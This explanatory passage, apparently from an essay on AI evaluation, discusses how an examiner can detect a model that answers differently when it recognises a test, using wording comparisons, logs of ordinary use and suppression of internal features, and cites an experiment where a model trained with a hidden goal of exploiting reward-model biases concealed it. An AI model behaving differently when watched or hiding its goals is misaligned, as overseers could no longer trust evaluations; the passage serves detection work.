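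Imperfect recognition is easy to mistake for noise. If the model recognises 90% of the examiner's prompts, it will say no to numbers like 24 about nine times in ten. An examiner who expects a noise rate of 10% will see the results that "powers of two" predicts. The examiner may be able to tell the two apart by looking at how the prompts are worded, because imperfect recognition should produce wrong yeses mostly on prompts that look like ordinary requests, while random errors should be spread evenly.

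Records of ordinary use are better evidence if they date from before the examination or if nothing in the prompts revealed it. If the model followed "powers of two" with 10% noise, the probability of five logged yeses to numbers like 24 would be only 1 in 100,000. The examiner can also add "looks like a test" to the list of suspected cues and ask about the same number in both test-like and ordinary wording.

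If an examiner can't disguise a test as an ordinary prompt, the model's internal features might still help show which rule it follows. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that scored its answers. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but its internal features showed signs of it. An examiner could look for a feature that is active in test prompts and inactive in ordinary ones, suppress it, and ask about 24 again. A change from no to yes would suggest that the model had been following a rule for tests. The examiner would also need to suppress some unrelated features, to check that disturbing the network doesn't cause the same change.
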